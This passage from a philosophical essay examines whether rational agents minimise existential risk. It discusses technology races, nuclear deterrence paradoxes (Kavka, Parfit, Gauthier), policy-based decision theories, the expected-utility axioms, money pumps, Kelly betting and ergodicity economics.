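Countries can also offer rewards. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries give up nuclear weapons and receive help with peaceful nuclear technology. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a similar bargain, in which the state that is behind in a technology race agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps to the deal out of self-interest. But when winning the race is very valuable, the bargain works only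 if the leader's advantage is neither too small nor too large.

Some rivals will hold back even without a deal. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that if hostility is moderate or the lagging state isn't very capable, that state won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Inspections can make a race more dangerous, however, if they reveal that two bitter rivals are nearly level, because both may then cut back on safety, as they do in the race models.

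The economist Scott Barrett found another solution in his theoretical work on climate treaties. If everyone knows the exact threshold for catastrophe, countries may no longer have a reason to leave the effort to others. Suppose that the ten states can safely run five programmes between them, but a sixth would certainly destroy them all. Once five are running, another state would gain 1 and lose 1,000 by starting a sixth, so it refrains. The states still have to agree on which five will go ahead and trust one another to comply, because a state that expects others to cross the threshold anyway has no reason to hold back. But if they all expect everyone to keep to the agreement, nobody gains by breaking it, so they face a coordination problem, which is much easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma.

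Barrett's result depends on how precisely people know the threshold. If the fatal programme is equally likely to be any one from the 1st to the 2,000th, each new programme has a 0.05% chance of being the fatal one, and the states face the original dilemma again. They would hold back out of self-interest only if they could narrow the possibilities to fewer than 1,000. People seem unlikely to know the threshold that precisely for most new technologies, because nobody has experience of the catastrophe they might cause.

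### Is the fault in rationality or in the game?

None of the ten states reasons badly, so better reasoning won't make them safe, and it can even make them less safe. Suppose they all wrongly believe that the programme carries a 0.15% risk. Each expects to lose 1.5 in return for 1, so none of them runs it. If better research then shows that the true risk is 0.05%, all ten will go ahead, and the chance of destruction will rise from zero to about 0.5%. Their beliefs have become more accurate and their goals haven't changed. This is a counterexample to the assumption that existential risk falls toward zero as decision-makers become more rational, at least when they ignore the harm to others and can't make binding agreements.

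The unilateralist's curse is different because it involves a mistake. People fall victim to it when they ignore the evidence that other people's restraint provides. Bostrom and colleagues point out that sufficiently rational people could correct for this without talking to each other, although they doubt that real people can do the calculation. More rationality would therefore reduce the risk in groups that share the same goals.

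Ten fully rational states would have good reason to set up inspections and penalties, since each would gain about 4 by avoiding the disaster. But each would prefer the others to pay for the inspectors, and a state that expected to win a race might not want an agreement at all. States can work out which institutions they need and may still not create them. If they do create them, all ten will leave the programme alone, even though their beliefs and selfish goals haven't changed.

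## When acting rationally is not the best policy

The threat of penalties can keep a state from running a dangerous programme, but penalties often hurt the countries that impose them. If the programme has already run and there is no later offence to deter, a country that always chooses the best available act won't impose a penalty that hurts it, and any state that knows this can ignore the threat. The country would be safer if others could count on it to impose the penalty, even though doing so would by then be a mistake.

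The economist Thomas Schelling made such cases famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Kavka (1978) writes in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* that Schelling and others showed that someone trying to deter an attack may gain from being irrational, having fewer options or knowing less. A small country may deter a large one if it is disposed to resist any invasion, even when resistance would be suicidal. A country that hands its weapons to a machine programmed to retaliate can no longer choose to hold back. A shop assistant who doesn't know the combination of the safe can't be forced to open it.

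Installing the machine may be the best act at the time, so someone can make this kind of commitment and still choose the best act on every occasion. Cases are harder when people have only their own intentions to bind them.

### Dispositions that pay

Suppose your car breaks down in a desert at midnight and the only other driver is a stranger. You offer a large reward for a lift, but you can't pay until you get home. You are a hopeless liar, and you know that you never do anything you believe will be worse for you. Once you are home, paying would be worse for you, so you know you wouldn't pay. The stranger can see this in your face, so you spend the night in the desert.

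The philosopher Derek Parfit described this case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If the lift is worth 1,000 to you and the reward is 100, a trustworthy person in your place would gain 900. You can't get the same result by deciding on the spot to keep your promise, because you can't decide to do something you know you won't do.

Parfit's target is the Self-interest Theory, which gives each person the aim that their own life should go as well as possible. He calls a theory indirectly self-defeating for someone if trying to achieve the aims it gives them causes them to achieve those aims less well. He excludes people who do badly through poor judgement, such as a thief who keeps getting caught, because the fault is theirs, not the theory's. The stranded driver makes no such mistake and does badly only because of a disposition.

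The problem can arise even when nobody else can read your mind. Parfit's other example is Kate, a writer who cares so much about her books that she works until she collapses and becomes depressed. She would be happier if she worked less, but to always stop in time she would have to care much less about her books, and then the work would bore her. She is better off caring this much, even though it sometimes makes her do what is worse for her.

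Parfit denies that the Self-interest Theory condemns itself in these cases. Under the theory, people should aim to make their lives go well, and being rational is not a further aim. If the driver could become trustworthy by forming new habits, the theory would require the driver to do so. This is a good defence, but it implies that the people who are most rational by the theory's standard may do worse than others and have good reason to change.

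Parfit calls an extreme version of this "rational irrationality". *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) returns to a case based on Schelling's work, in which a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. Even if the man obeys, the robber may kill him and the children to avoid being caught. So the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats are now useless. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit thinks taking the drug was rational and burning the manuscripts was not, even though the drug led the man to burn them.

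### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, asked whether people can get the same result without a drug, just by forming an intention. In his example, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your account hours before the time for drinking. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

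You can't intend to drink the toxin while planning to change your mind once you have been paid. You would gladly accept a day's illness for a million dollars, so you might resolve to drink it. But tomorrow afternoon you will already know whether you have the money, and drinking will only make you ill. The contract also rules out tricks such as hypnosis or hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink.

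Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they like, because intentions depend on reasons for acting, just as beliefs depend on evidence. The money is a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it. A rational person may therefore miss out on the money, while someone with an irrational devotion to keeping resolutions collects it.

### Nuclear threats

The same gap between intending and acting is much more serious in nuclear deterrence. Kavka (1978) imagines a country that believes only the threat of nuclear retaliation can reliably protect it from a nuclear attack. If an attack came, retaliation would punish the leaders responsible and stop them from dominating the world, but it would kill many millions of innocent people.

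He calls this a special deterrent situation if it meets four conditions:

1. The country probably has to intend to retaliate in order to prevent the attack.
2. The intention would very probably work.
3. Retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack, or less.
4. If the attack came anyway, the country would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Suppose an attack would do 100 units of harm and has a 10% chance of happening if the country makes no threat. A sincere threat reduces the chance to 1%, but an attack would then lead to a nuclear exchange that does 600 units of harm in total.

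| Policy | Chance of attack | Total cost if attacked | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Sincere threat | 1% | 600 | 6 |
| Bluff that works | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| Bluff that the rival discovers | 10% | 100 | 10 |

The sincere threat has a lower expected loss than no threat. But once an attack has happened, retaliating raises the loss from 100 to 600 and achieves nothing. The example fits Kavka's third condition only loosely, because retaliation adds five times as much harm as the attack, but the threat is still the better policy.

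A bluff would be better still if it worked. If the rival discovers the bluff with probability *q*, its expected loss is 1 + 9*q*, which is less than 6 if *q* is below 5/9, or about 56%. Kavka accepts that bluffing is usually promising and that special deterrent situations are therefore rare. But leaks or spies might expose a government's bluff, and writers on nuclear strategy have often claimed that deterrence works only if a country really intends to retaliate.

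The threat becomes the worse policy when the loss from an exchange exceeds 1,000, because a 1% chance of losing 1,000 is as bad as a 10% chance of losing 100. Kavka mentions that fallout from the retaliation might destroy the human race. If extinction counts as a loss of 100,000, a threat that would cause it if carried out is worth making only if it cuts the chance of attack below 1 in 10,000, and it is hard to see how anybody could be confident that it does.

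Keeping up the threat for a long time makes this worse. If the chance of attack with the threat in place is 1% per decade, there is about a 39% chance of an exchange within 500 years. Without the threat, the country would expect about five attacks in that time. These would be terrible, but humanity could survive them if each did only the damage assumed here. If an exchange would end humanity, the threat makes attacks less likely but creates about a 39% chance of extinction over those 500 years.

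Kavka was mainly interested in what such cases imply for morality, and he found three paradoxes. It can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out, because the intention affects what other people do even if nobody acts on it. But a fully rational and good person can't form this intention, because they don't intend to do what they have conclusive reasons not to do. So it can be right for good people to try to corrupt themselves, perhaps through a re-education programme that leaves them caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. By the same argument, if people are already prepared to retaliate, it can be wrong for them to reform.

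The philosopher Anthony Kenny avoided these conclusions by arguing that if using the weapons is wrong, so is intending to use them. In the example, a country that followed his advice would raise its expected loss from 6 to 10. Kavka says we would respect people who let a disaster happen rather than corrupt themselves, but suspect them of caring too much about their own purity.

### After the threat has failed

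David Gauthier, a philosopher who wanted to show that keeping agreements is rational, originally took the opposite view from Kenny. According to MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, Gauthier argued that an intention is rational if forming it best serves your ends, and that if an intention is rational, so is acting on it. On this view, retaliation can be rational even when it is pointless.

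By the time he wrote *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier had given up this defence of deterrence, but he still thought that promises could create reasons to act. He imagines two farmers who would both do better by harvesting together than alone. One farmer's crops ripen a week earlier, and he plans to move to Florida after the harvest. Once he has received help, he gains nothing by returning it. His neighbour knows this and refuses to help, so they both harvest alone.

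Gauthier thinks the first farmer has misunderstood his own reasons. The farmer would do best by sincerely assuring his neighbour of help and then not giving it, but nobody can choose to do both, since an assurance isn't sincere if you already plan to break it. The best course he can choose is to give the assurance and keep it. Gauthier concludes that it is rational to keep a commitment if you expect to end up better off than if you had never made it. By this test you should drink the toxin, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

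He also points out that people would gladly spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube set to release the toxin into their mouths at eight in the morning, if that would convince the billionaire. Deciding to drink the toxin gets the same money without the uncomfortable night. But this argument doesn't help someone who can't form the intention, and Kavka's puzzle is about whether a rational person can.

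Threats usually fail Gauthier's test. If a threat doesn't deter an attack, carrying it out leaves you worse off than if you had never made it. But some useful assurances fail too. In another of Gauthier's examples, harvesting alone is worth 5 to one farmer and 9 to the other. If they help each other, the second farmer gets 10, while the first has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting nothing, so an unconditional assurance of help is worth 6.4 to the first farmer. But under the test, he should break it if he is unlucky, which would leave the second farmer with nothing. The second farmer can then expect only 8 from helping, less than the 9 he would get alone, so he refuses.

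Gauthier solves this by applying the test to policies. A farmer who often makes such agreements can keep his word after an unlucky harvest and still expect to be better off than if he had never made any. A firm may likewise lose money by punishing one rival's price cut but gain overall from punishing every such cut. This makes some threats rational, but not what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, which would bring utter disaster on the person who carried it out. No earlier gains could make up for that. He accepts that a rational agent can't sincerely make such a threat even when it would have been the best protection.

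Gauthier's test gives strange results for threats that are less than apocalyptic. Suppose the country in the nuclear example faces the same danger every year. Without a threat, it would expect to lose 610 over 61 years. If its threat keeps the peace for 60 years and then fails, and the country loses 600 in the exchange that follows, it is still slightly better off than it would have expected to be without the threat. So, counting only past gains, the test makes retaliation rational in year 61 but not in year 10, although it is just as pointless in both.

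Parfit makes a similar objection. In his example, two people live on a desert island, and the first tries to enslave the second by threatening to set off a bomb. The second escapes by becoming someone who ignores threats, which also saves his life. Later, the first has a lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. It would be absurd for the second to die over a coconut just because ignoring threats was once useful. Parfit points out that even if people would do better by believing Gauthier's theory, this wouldn't make the theory true.

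The philosopher David Lewis agreed with Parfit that a person can have good reason to become disposed to act irrationally. In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), he insists on judging the intention and the act separately. Forming the intention to retaliate may be right even if retaliating later would be wrong, because they are different acts.

Edward McClennen defended a position closer to Gauthier's in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A "sophisticated" chooser predicts which plans they will later abandon and picks the best remaining plan, perhaps giving something up to bind themselves to it. A "resolute" chooser picks the best plan and follows it because it was the best plan, and so avoids that sacrifice. Resolute choice is attractive for promises and personal projects, but if it applied to every threat, it would require people to carry out pointless retaliation.

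Parfit and Lewis would both encourage people to acquire useful dispositions if they can. Their disagreement with Gauthier's earlier view matters most after deterrence has failed. A commander who followed their advice at that point would hold fire, which is clearly better if firing might end humanity. But if the rival could predict this, the country would again have no threat and an expected loss of 10.

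Lewis argues that real nuclear deterrence doesn't present this dilemma, because retaliation might have a purpose. After an attack, a president wouldn't know how much of the country was left, or whether a counterattack might destroy unfired missiles and help to stop the war. Lewis thinks that the intention to retaliate only when it would be right is frightening enough to deter an attack. If a threat of limited retaliation left a 1.5% chance of attack and an exchange meant a loss of 300, the expected loss would be 4.5, compared with 6 for a threat of all-out retaliation.

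Whether limited threats work so well is a factual question. Lewis notes that America's much smaller arsenal of the late 1940s seemed to deter Stalin, but we can't know whether Stalin would have attacked without it. Lewis's argument about the president's uncertainty is more convincing. It gives a good reason not to plan for pointless retaliation, since a less destructive threat may protect a country just as well.

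### Choosing policies instead of acts

Some newer decision theories define a rational decision in terms of the choice of policy. In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, a policy assigns an action to every possible observation. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility as judged before it observes anything, and then follows that policy whatever it observes.

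Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in a 2017 paper of that name, treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. Anyone who predicts the agent accurately is in effect working out the same function, so the agent chooses the output that would have the best results overall, including through those predictions. Under this theory, the stranded driver should pay the reward, because a driver who would pay gets the lift. By the same reasoning, if a nuclear rival can accurately predict how the country will decide, the country should retaliate when the loss from an exchange is 600 but not when it is more than 1,000.

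In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill objects to the theory with a thought experiment. You must take one of two boxes, and the right-hand one costs $100. Long ago, a predictor put a bomb in the left-hand box if she expected you to take the right-hand one, and otherwise left it empty. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. You can see a bomb in the left-hand box. According to MacAskill, functional decision theory tells you to take that box and burn to death, because people who would take it nearly always find it empty and save $100.

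Defenders of the theory can reply that such people almost never see the bomb. That is a good reason to want this disposition in advance, but it gives the unlucky person who does see the bomb no reason to die. Similarly, someone who has survived a nuclear attack could object that a good reason to want a disposition to retaliate before the attack gives them no reason to retaliate now.

### When the estimates are bad

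Calculating can also lead people to do badly even when nobody is trying to predict them. Parfit set aside failures caused by bad judgement because they don't show that a theory is wrong, but these failures still matter to anyone deciding whether to rely on a calculation.

In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler explain why this can happen even when every estimate is unbiased. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the option that looks best is especially likely to have been overestimated. Suppose three options are all worth nothing, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will then average about 0.85, or about 1.54 if there are ten options.

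A laboratory could become overconfident about safety by picking the experiment that looks safest. Suppose it compares ten experiments that each carry a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster, but its estimates are typically too high or too low by a factor of ten. It will typically estimate the risk of the experiment it picks at about 1 in 350,000.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate toward what you would have expected before making it, moving unreliable estimates further. Suppose options of a certain kind are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. You estimate option A's value at 10 from a careful study with a typical error of 1, and option B's at 15 from a rough guess with a typical error of 10. The corrected values are about 9.6 for A and 3 for B, so A is the better choice even though B had the higher estimate.

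A test of investment strategies gives some idea of how badly optimisation can do in practice. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal used seven sets of monthly returns to compare 14 ways of calculating the best portfolio with simply putting the same amount into every asset. For each month, they calculated the portfolios from earlier returns only, typically those of the previous ten years, and then recorded how the portfolios did.

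None of the 14 methods consistently beat equal shares. One measure of performance was the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much returns vary. For a group of American industry sectors, equal shares had a ratio of 0.19. The best fixed portfolio chosen with hindsight would have had 0.38, but the standard optimising method, which used only past returns, had a ratio of 0.08. In simulations based on the American stock market, this method needed about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

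These results are about methods that rely heavily on past returns, so investors with better information might do better. Equal shares worked partly because each asset was a reasonable investment and no single mistake was fatal, so the results don't suggest treating every option equally when one of them might kill everybody.

When mistakes can be fatal, a strict rule may do better than case-by-case calculation. Suppose that 99 of every 100 proposed experiments are safe and bring a benefit of 1, and the other would cause a loss of 1,000. Reviewers approve all the safe experiments, but also 20% of the dangerous ones. The average result per proposal is 0.99 − 0.01 × 0.2 × 1,000, or about −1, so it would be better to ban all such experiments and get 0. But if the reviewers approved only 5% of the dangerous ones, the average would be about +0.5, and review would be better than a ban.

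Reviewers who took their own error rate into account would reach the same conclusions. If they miss 20% of dangerous experiments, about 1 in 500 of those they approve is dangerous, so they should reject even experiments that look safe. The case for the ban therefore also rests on a calculation, but someone can do it once, in advance, instead of trusting the reviewers' judgement each time.

So it isn't always best to calculate, or to choose the best act on each occasion. If "acting rationally is always the best policy" means that either of these is always best, the second of Goetz's assumptions is false. If it means that people should adopt the best policy available to them, these cases don't count against it, because each shows that some other policy has better results. But adopting the best policy doesn't guarantee safety. If an exchange would end humanity and extinction counts as a loss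 of only 600, the best policy in the nuclear example is still the sincere threat, even though it has a 1% chance of killing everyone.

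## Why rationality is thought to require maximising an expectation

An agent that chooses policies instead of acts still needs a way to compare them. Most of the comparisons so far have used expected losses or expected utility, and Goetz's third assumption is that a rational agent has to compare options this way.

### The axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known axioms for consistent preferences in the 1940s. They apply to an agent choosing between gambles, which are lists of possible outcomes with known probabilities:

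1. Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when both gambles otherwise give C.

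Suppose the best possible outcome is a flourishing future, with a utility of 1, and the worst is extinction, with a utility of 0. By continuity, some gamble between the two is exactly as good as the present world. If that gamble has a 90% chance of the flourishing future, the present world has a utility of 0.9.

Suppose a research programme has a 40% chance of leading to the flourishing future, a 55% chance of changing nothing and a 5% chance of causing extinction. Independence lets us replace "changing nothing" with the 90% gamble, which is just as good. The programme is then equivalent to a gamble with a 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.9 = 89.5% chance of the flourishing future, and otherwise extinction. That is slightly worse than the 90% gamble, and therefore worse than changing nothing, so the agent should refuse the programme. Its expected utility is this probability, 0.895, and the same method works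 for any gamble with a finite number of outcomes.

Real decisions rarely come with known probabilities. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from axioms about its preferences between acts whose results depend on the state of the world. For example, suppose 30 of the 100 balls in an urn are red. Someone who would rather bet on rain tomorrow than on drawing a red ball, for the same prize, must think rain is more than 30% likely. Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle, which says that if two acts have the same result in some states, those states should make no difference to the choice between them. The resulting probabilities don't have to be accurate, so a laboratory that is wildly overconfident about its own safety can satisfy all of his axioms.

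Both theorems show only that an agent who satisfies the axioms chooses as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. They don't determine which function, so they don't require anyone to maximise expected money or lives, and a donor to either of Carlsmith and Balasubramanian's two charities can satisfy the axioms.

These utilities don't measure how good an outcome feels, either. The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* warns that people often confuse the two. A person might believe that saving 200 lives is exactly twice as good as saving 100 and still prefer saving 100 for certain to an even chance of saving 200. Their utility function would then reflect their caution as well as the value they place on lives.

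But the axioms do support Goetz's first premise, that maximisers accept small risks of extinction. If an agent prefers a slightly better life to its present one, and prefers both to extinction, the continuity axiom implies that some risk of extinction exactly balances the improvement. The agent will accept any smaller risk to get the better life. That balancing risk may be less than one in a trillion, but it must be greater than zero.

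### Money pumps and the Allais choices

The usual reason for obeying the axioms is that people who violate them may pay for something they could have had for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a new professor in 1955 whose preferences form a cycle. The professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant professorship to the full one. The dean has offered the full professorship and charges $20 for each switch to a contract the professor prefers. After three switches, the professor has the original offer again and is $60 poorer.

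A professor who foresaw this would refuse one of the trades, so Gustafsson also gives a version that works against people with foresight. The dean first offers to settle the full professorship at once for $20. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer the associate post, and if the professor refuses that too, the assistant post. The professor knows that they would accept the assistant post if it were offered, and would therefore accept the associate post before it. They would rather pay $20 for the full professorship than end up with the associate post, so they pay. If they had refused all three offers, they would have kept the full professorship without paying.

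This is a good argument for transitivity, but independence is more controversial because many sensible people violate it. The standard example comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In a simplified version, you will draw one of 100 lottery tickets. You choose between options A and B, and then, in a separate problem, between C and D.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
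| A | €1 million | €1 million | €1 million |
| B | nothing | €5 million | €1 million |
| C | €1 million | €1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | €5 million | nothing |

Most people choose A over B, because A guarantees a million, and D over C, because D offers a much bigger prize with only a slightly smaller chance of winning. But A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other tickets, A is the same as C and B is the same as D, so independence requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D.

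No utility function fits the usual choices, because preferring A to B means that 0.11 × *u*(€1 million) is greater than 0.10 × *u*(€5 million) + 0.01 × *u*(nothing), and preferring D to C means that the first quantity is smaller than the second. Savage made the usual choices when he first met a similar problem, but he changed his mind about one of them after listing the prizes by ticket number.

*On The Independence Axiom* defends the usual choices as rational. In the first problem, the last 89 tickets are part of a guaranteed million, and people with something certain to lose may reasonably be more cautious. Another defence is that winning nothing feels worse if you gave up a sure million. In that case the outcomes are different, and the choices don't violate independence. Gustafsson limits this defence by counting outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference.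 Otherwise, people could justify any set of choices by redescribing the outcomes.

The usual choices can also cost money. Suppose that if you draw one of the first 11 tickets, you can choose between a certain €1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of €5 million. Before the draw, planning to take the million amounts to option C, and planning to take the gamble amounts to option D. If you start with C, you will pay €1 to switch to D. But once you know you have drawn one of those 11 tickets, you may well prefer the certain million and pay another €1 to switch back. You have then paid €2 to end up with your original plan. If you draw one of the other tickets, you have paid €1 for nothing. Someone who would still prefer the gamble after the draw has the same problem with A and B.

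If you foresee switching back, you might pay €1 before the draw to remove the option of taking the million. But you could have had the gamble for free by choosing it when the time came.

Edward McClennen's resolute chooser avoids these losses by planning to take the gamble and then taking it. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond showed that agents must satisfy independence if they always carry out their plans and judge each choice only by what can still happen. Resolute choosers have to give up the second condition, and *On The Independence Axiom* concludes that a rational agent can do so.

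Gustafsson rejects this response, and it has an awkward result. Once you know you have one of the first 11 tickets, the other 89 can't affect you, but you turn down a million you would prefer because of a plan that took them into account. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that it would be absurd to die over a coconut because of an earlier policy has some reason to find this odd too. Still, the money pump shows only that people who consider just what lies ahead need independence to avoid paying for nothing, which doesn't prove that resolute choice is irrational.

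For continuity, Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump. Someone who refuses every risk of extinction, however small, would pay to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk and would almost certainly get nothing for the money. The loss isn't certain, though, because the payment has a tiny chance of saving humanity. Money pumps therefore give less support to continuity, which commits agents to accepting some risk of extinction, than to the other axioms.

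### The long-run argument

A more familiar argument for following expectations is that good and bad luck even out. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered his lunch companions a bet on a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One of them refused but said he would accept 100 such bets. The expected gain is $50 a bet, and over 100 bets the average gain is typically within about $15 of that. The chance of losing money overall is about 1 in 2,300. Over enough small, independent gambles, someone who always maximises expected money will almost certainly end up richer than someone who doesn't.

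Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), argued that his colleague was being inconsistent. If you would refuse the bet at any level of wealth you might reach during the series, you would refuse the hundredth bet however the first 99 turned out. The 99th would then effectively be the last, so you would refuse it too, and so on back to the first. Taking 100 bets makes the average gain more predictable, but it makes the total less predictable and raises the largest possible loss from $100 to $10,000. Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $1 against $2, which would have divided the original risk among many small bets.

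Samuelson noted that his result doesn't apply to people who would accept a single bet if they were a little richer. Ross (1999) shows that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with maximising expected utility and is quite common.

The long-run argument fails when each gamble multiplies the wealth left by the last one. Suppose a gambler has a 60% chance of winning each of a series of even-money bets. Staking everything every time maximises expected wealth, which grows by 20% per bet. But the chance of having any money left after *n* bets is 0.6^*n*, or about 0.6% after ten.

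In 1956 John Kelly worked out what fraction of their wealth a gambler should stake for the fastest long-run growth. For a simple bet, that fraction is the expected gain per dollar staked divided by the odds. Here it is 0.2/1, so the gambler should stake 20% of their wealth each time. A win multiplies wealth by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8, so wealth typically grows by a factor of 1.2^0.6 × 0.8^0.4, or about 2%, per bet. The table shows wealth after 100 bets as a multiple of starting wealth.

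| Stake on each bet | Average wealth | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 50 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 2,200 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 83 million | 0 |

A few enormous fortunes account for most of the high averages. With a stake of 40%, more than half of gamblers lose over a fifth of their money.

Kelly's rule also maximises an expectation, that of the logarithm of wealth. A gambler with logarithmic utility would stake 20% even on a single bet, without thinking about the long run. The example therefore counts against maximising expected money but not against maximising expected utility.

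### Is Kelly's rule a rule of rationality?

Samuelson (1971), in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, accepted that Kelly's rule will almost certainly leave people richer in the long run than any significantly different strategy, but denied that this makes it the best rule for everyone. In the example, a gambler whose utility function has a curvature of 2 should stake about 10% on each bet, and one with a curvature of 0.5 should stake about 38%, however many bets they make. Samuelson showed that for such people Kelly's rule never becomes a good approximation to the best strategy.

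He had already pointed out a problem with choosing whichever option is more likely to leave you better off. Suppose gamble X has a 51% chance of winning $1 and a 49% chance of losing $100, while gamble Z has a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of winning $100. By this rule, X is better than not gambling, and not gambling is better than Z. But Z gives a better result than X about 74% of the time, so Z is also better than X. These preferences form a cycle, as the professor's did. Kelly's supporters can avoid this by comparing strategies over an infinite series of bets, but any series a person can actually make is finite.

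Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, agrees with Samuelson's theory but still recommends Kelly's rule, or a more cautious version of it, for many investors. In one simulation, 1,000 investors each made 700 bets with an expected gain of 14% on the amount staked. With full Kelly stakes, 166 of them ended with more than 100 times their starting wealth, but 130 made no profit and one lost 98%. With half the Kelly stakes, 46 made no profit, but only one ended with more than 100 times their starting wealth. As Samuelson said, the choice between these results depends on how much risk people want to take.

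The physicist Ole Peters has a more radical view. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou 2018, revised September 2026) describes a coin toss that raises a gambler's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5% a toss. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so almost everyone who keeps playing loses about 5% a toss.

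Peters and Adamou call a quantity ergodic if its average over time equals its average over all possible results. Wealth in this game is not ergodic, and they think people should maximise its long-run growth instead of its expectation. On their account, the right utility function depends on how wealth changes. It is linear if gains and losses are added to wealth and logarithmic if they multiply it, and the revised paper extends the method to many other processes. This would remove the freedom that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves in choosing a utility function.

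Critics reply that expected utility theory never relied on averages over time. *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) points out that the theory applies equally to one person making one choice. It also gives an example in which growth rates are a bad guide. Process A divides your wealth by 1,000 in each of three rounds. Process B also lasts three rounds, each with a 99.99% chance of multiplying your wealth by 10 and a 0.01% chance of dividing it by 10^200,000. A has the higher long-run growth rate, but nearly everyone would choose B, which will almost certainly turn $10,000 into $10 million. Over 100,000 rounds, B would almost certainly ruin them, so the example is a good objection to using growth rates for short series but not for very long ones.

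In *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, Toda (2023) compares how much an investor should put into shares under the two theories. Suppose shares earn an average of 6 percentage points a year more than a safe investment, with a volatility of 20%. Under the growth rule, everyone should borrow and put 150% of their wealth into shares. Under expected utility theory, the figure is 150% divided by the curvature, or 50% for someone with a curvature of 3.

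Toda calls ergodicity economics pseudoscience because it has produced so few testable predictions. This is too harsh, because Peters and Adamou predict that people will take different risks when their wealth changes in a different way, and they cite experiments that support this. Doctor and colleagues criticise an early experiment of this kind because participants made 312 choices in each condition but only ten, picked at random, affected their pay. These experiments test how people behave, so they can't show that the cautious investor is irrational.

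The growth rule also forbids any chance of losing everything, whatever the benefit, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If we treated extinction as losing everything, the rule would have forbidden the atomic bomb test at odds of three in a million. But almost everything people do carries some tiny chance of contributing to extinction, and the rule couldn't rank any of those options because it would value them all at minus infinity.

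Agents who maximise expected value can take ruin into account by counting the opportunities they would lose. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant whose user leaves when their satisfaction falls to zero. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of adding 10 to the user's satisfaction and a 10% chance of removing 20. A very detailed answer has a 95% chance of adding 10 and a 5% chance of removing 100. The moderate answer has the higher expected value, 7 against 4.5.

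But if satisfaction is at 30, the assistant can't lose more than 30. With one answer left, the detailed answer is therefore worth 8 to the assistant, so the assistant takes the bigger risk. With four answers left, the moderate answer is better, because losing the user would also mean losing later rewards. A maximiser may be careful or reckless about ruin, depending on how much reward it expects later and how much of the loss it bears.

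### A game with no best place to stop

In a comment on his own post, Goetz described a game in which counting later opportunities makes the problem worse. A perfectly reliable being offers you cards from an endless deck. Half the cards have a star, a tenth have a skull and the rest are blank. Each star doubles your utility for the rest of your life, and a skull kills you. How many cards should you draw?

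If death has a utility of 0 and your present life has a utility of 1, drawing the first card has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.4. Each further draw multiplies expected utility by 1.4. After ten draws, expected utility is about 29, but your chance of survival is 35%. After 100 draws, expected utility is about 400 trillion, and your chance of survival is about 1 in 38,000.

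However many cards you plan to draw, planning to draw one more has a higher expected utility, so no number is best. Drawing for ever is the worst plan, because it means certain death. A maximiser that considers each card separately will keep drawing until it dies. It would do better to choose a number in advance and stick to it, but it could never justify that number over a larger one.

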